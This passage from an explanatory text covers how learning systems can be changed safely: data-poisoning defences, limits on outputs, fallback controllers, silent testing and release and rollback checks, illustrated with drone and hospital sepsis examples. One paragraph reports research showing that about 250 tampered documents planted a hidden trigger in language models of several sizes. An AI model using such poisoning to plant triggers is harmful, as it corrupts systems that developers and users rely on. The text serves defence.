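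The damage depends on the task. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated how much harm an attacker could do to simple classifiers, assuming that the developer removes records that look unusual. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, adding 3% tampered reviews could raise the error from 12% to 23%. Classifiers for two image tasks were much more resistant.

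Even a small share of bad data can compromise a large model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 tampered documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. It took no more tampered documents to plant the trigger in the largest model than in the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, and the researchers did not test whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

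One defence guarantees a limit on how much any record can influence the result. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. Each tampered record added to the data goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 models classify a patient as septic and 15 do not. Nine added records could at worst make the vote 26 to 24, leaving the decision unchanged, but a tenth could produce a tie.

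The drawback is that each model trains on only a fiftieth of the data. For handwritten digits, the guarantee held for at least half of the test images even with more than 500 added images, but for small colour photographs it covered only nine added images. Organisations can also limit how much each account contributes, though this doesn't stop an attacker from opening more accounts.

### Limits on what may change

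If nobody can test every future version, engineers can restrict the versions that are possible. In the simplified drone example, the drag at speed v in a headwind w was v² + 2wv + w², and the drone estimated the coefficients 2w and w² in flight. Suppose its software never lets them exceed the values for a headwind of 12, which are 24 and 144. At a speed of 5, the largest drag it can predict is

25 + 24 × 5 + 144 = 289.

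An engineer can calculate this for every speed and check that the motors would respond safely, without flying the drone with each set of coefficients. The calculation is simple because the prediction is a weighted sum.

In a deep network, a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the output, so it is safer to limit changes to the output than changes to the weights. A hospital could require an updated sepsis model's risk estimate for each patient to stay within 10 percentage points of the approved model's. If the alert threshold is 20%, every patient the approved model puts above 30% will still trigger an alert. But the limit also blocks corrections the hospital needs. If the approved model gives feverish patients a 40% risk during a pandemic and the true risk is 5%, the updated model can go no lower than 30%, so the false alarms continue.

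For robots, the limit can apply to movement. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, a machine whose control system evolves by itself must not act outside its defined task and movement space. An inspector can check this without understanding what the controller has learned.

### A simple controller in reserve

Another way to allow change is to pair the learning system with a tested fallback. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this design. A complex controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches control to a simple, well-tested controller before the machine reaches a state that the simple one could not recover from.

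Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 8 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 8 metres, to stop. If the monitor needs a tenth of a second to take over from the learning controller, the drone travels another 0.8 metres. The monitor must therefore start taking over at least 8.8 metres from the wall, whatever the learning controller is doing. Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the brakes, however often the rest changes.

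The fallback depends on written assumptions, which can be wrong at the place of use. If a tailwind reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 11.5 metres to stop and hits the wall. A monitor that takes over too early is also a problem, because the drone rarely gets to use what it has learned.

This design also requires an action that is safe in almost any situation. A car can often pull over, but a sepsis model has no equivalent. When the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its alert, it fell back on doctors and nurses working without one, which was reasonable because they still knew how. After years of relying on alerts, a hospital's staff may be less able to work without them than the hospital expects.

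### Running the update silently

A hospital can run a new version on real patients while staff see only the old version's predictions. Because both versions score the same patients, the hospital only needs to look at the cases where they disagree. Suppose that among 200 septic patients, the new version catches 14 that the old one misses, and the old one catches 6 that the new one misses. The net gain is 8 patients. If the versions were equally good, the standard deviation of this difference would be about √(14 + 6), or 4.5, so the gain is 1.8 standard deviations. Testing the versions on separate groups of 200 septic patients would give a standard deviation of nearly 8, so the same gain could easily be chance.

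However, the comparison tends to make the silent version look better than it is. When only the old version flags a patient, staff may treat the patient early and prevent sepsis. The records then show a false alarm by the old version and a correct negative by the new one. When only the new version flags a patient, staff don't see the alert and so don't act on it, and if sepsis develops, the records show a correct prediction. The hospital can reduce this bias by having doctors review the cases where the two versions disagree.

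Silent running reveals much less about a robot's controller, because the robot doesn't carry out the movements the controller proposes. If the first proposed movement would have made the robot stumble, the test can't show whether the robot would have recovered.

### Tests before release, and going back

Even if developers test every update before release, they can accidentally choose one that only looks better. Suppose a team tries 20 updates that make no real difference, scores each with a standard error of 2 points, and keeps the best. If the errors are independent, the winner will appear about 3.7 points better than the old version on average. The team needs to test the winner on fresh cases before releasing it.

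A check should compare each update with both the original version and the previous one. If the rule only limits the loss from the previous version to half a point, ten updates can lose 5 points in total without any of them failing.

An average can hide worse performance in one group of patients. Subasri and colleagues found that changes in how often a Toronto hospital ordered two blood tests reduced the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and raised it by 0.07 for younger ones. A release test therefore needs separate pass marks for important groups, though results for small groups will be noisier.

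The hospital can undo a bad update by returning to an earlier version if it kept the old weights, thresholds and data-preparation code together. It must also remove any tampered or faulty data, or the model will learn the same thing again at the next update. The old version may also no longer fit, since the hospital presumably had a reason to update it.

The main weakness of going back to an earlier version of a model is that somebody has to notice the problem first. If a hospital has 50 septic patients a quarter and the share its model catches falls from 80% to 70%, staff could attribute the drop to chance. After six months, the model would have missed 10 more patients than it would have at the earlier rate.

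A vendor with a shared model can find out faster. If it releases the update to ten hospitals first, together they see 500 septic patients in a quarter. The standard error is then under 2 points, so the vendor can see the fall clearly and withhold the update from the other ninety hospitals. With a separate model for each hospital, the vendor can pool results to judge the procedure, but a fault in one hospital's version will show up only among that hospital's patients.
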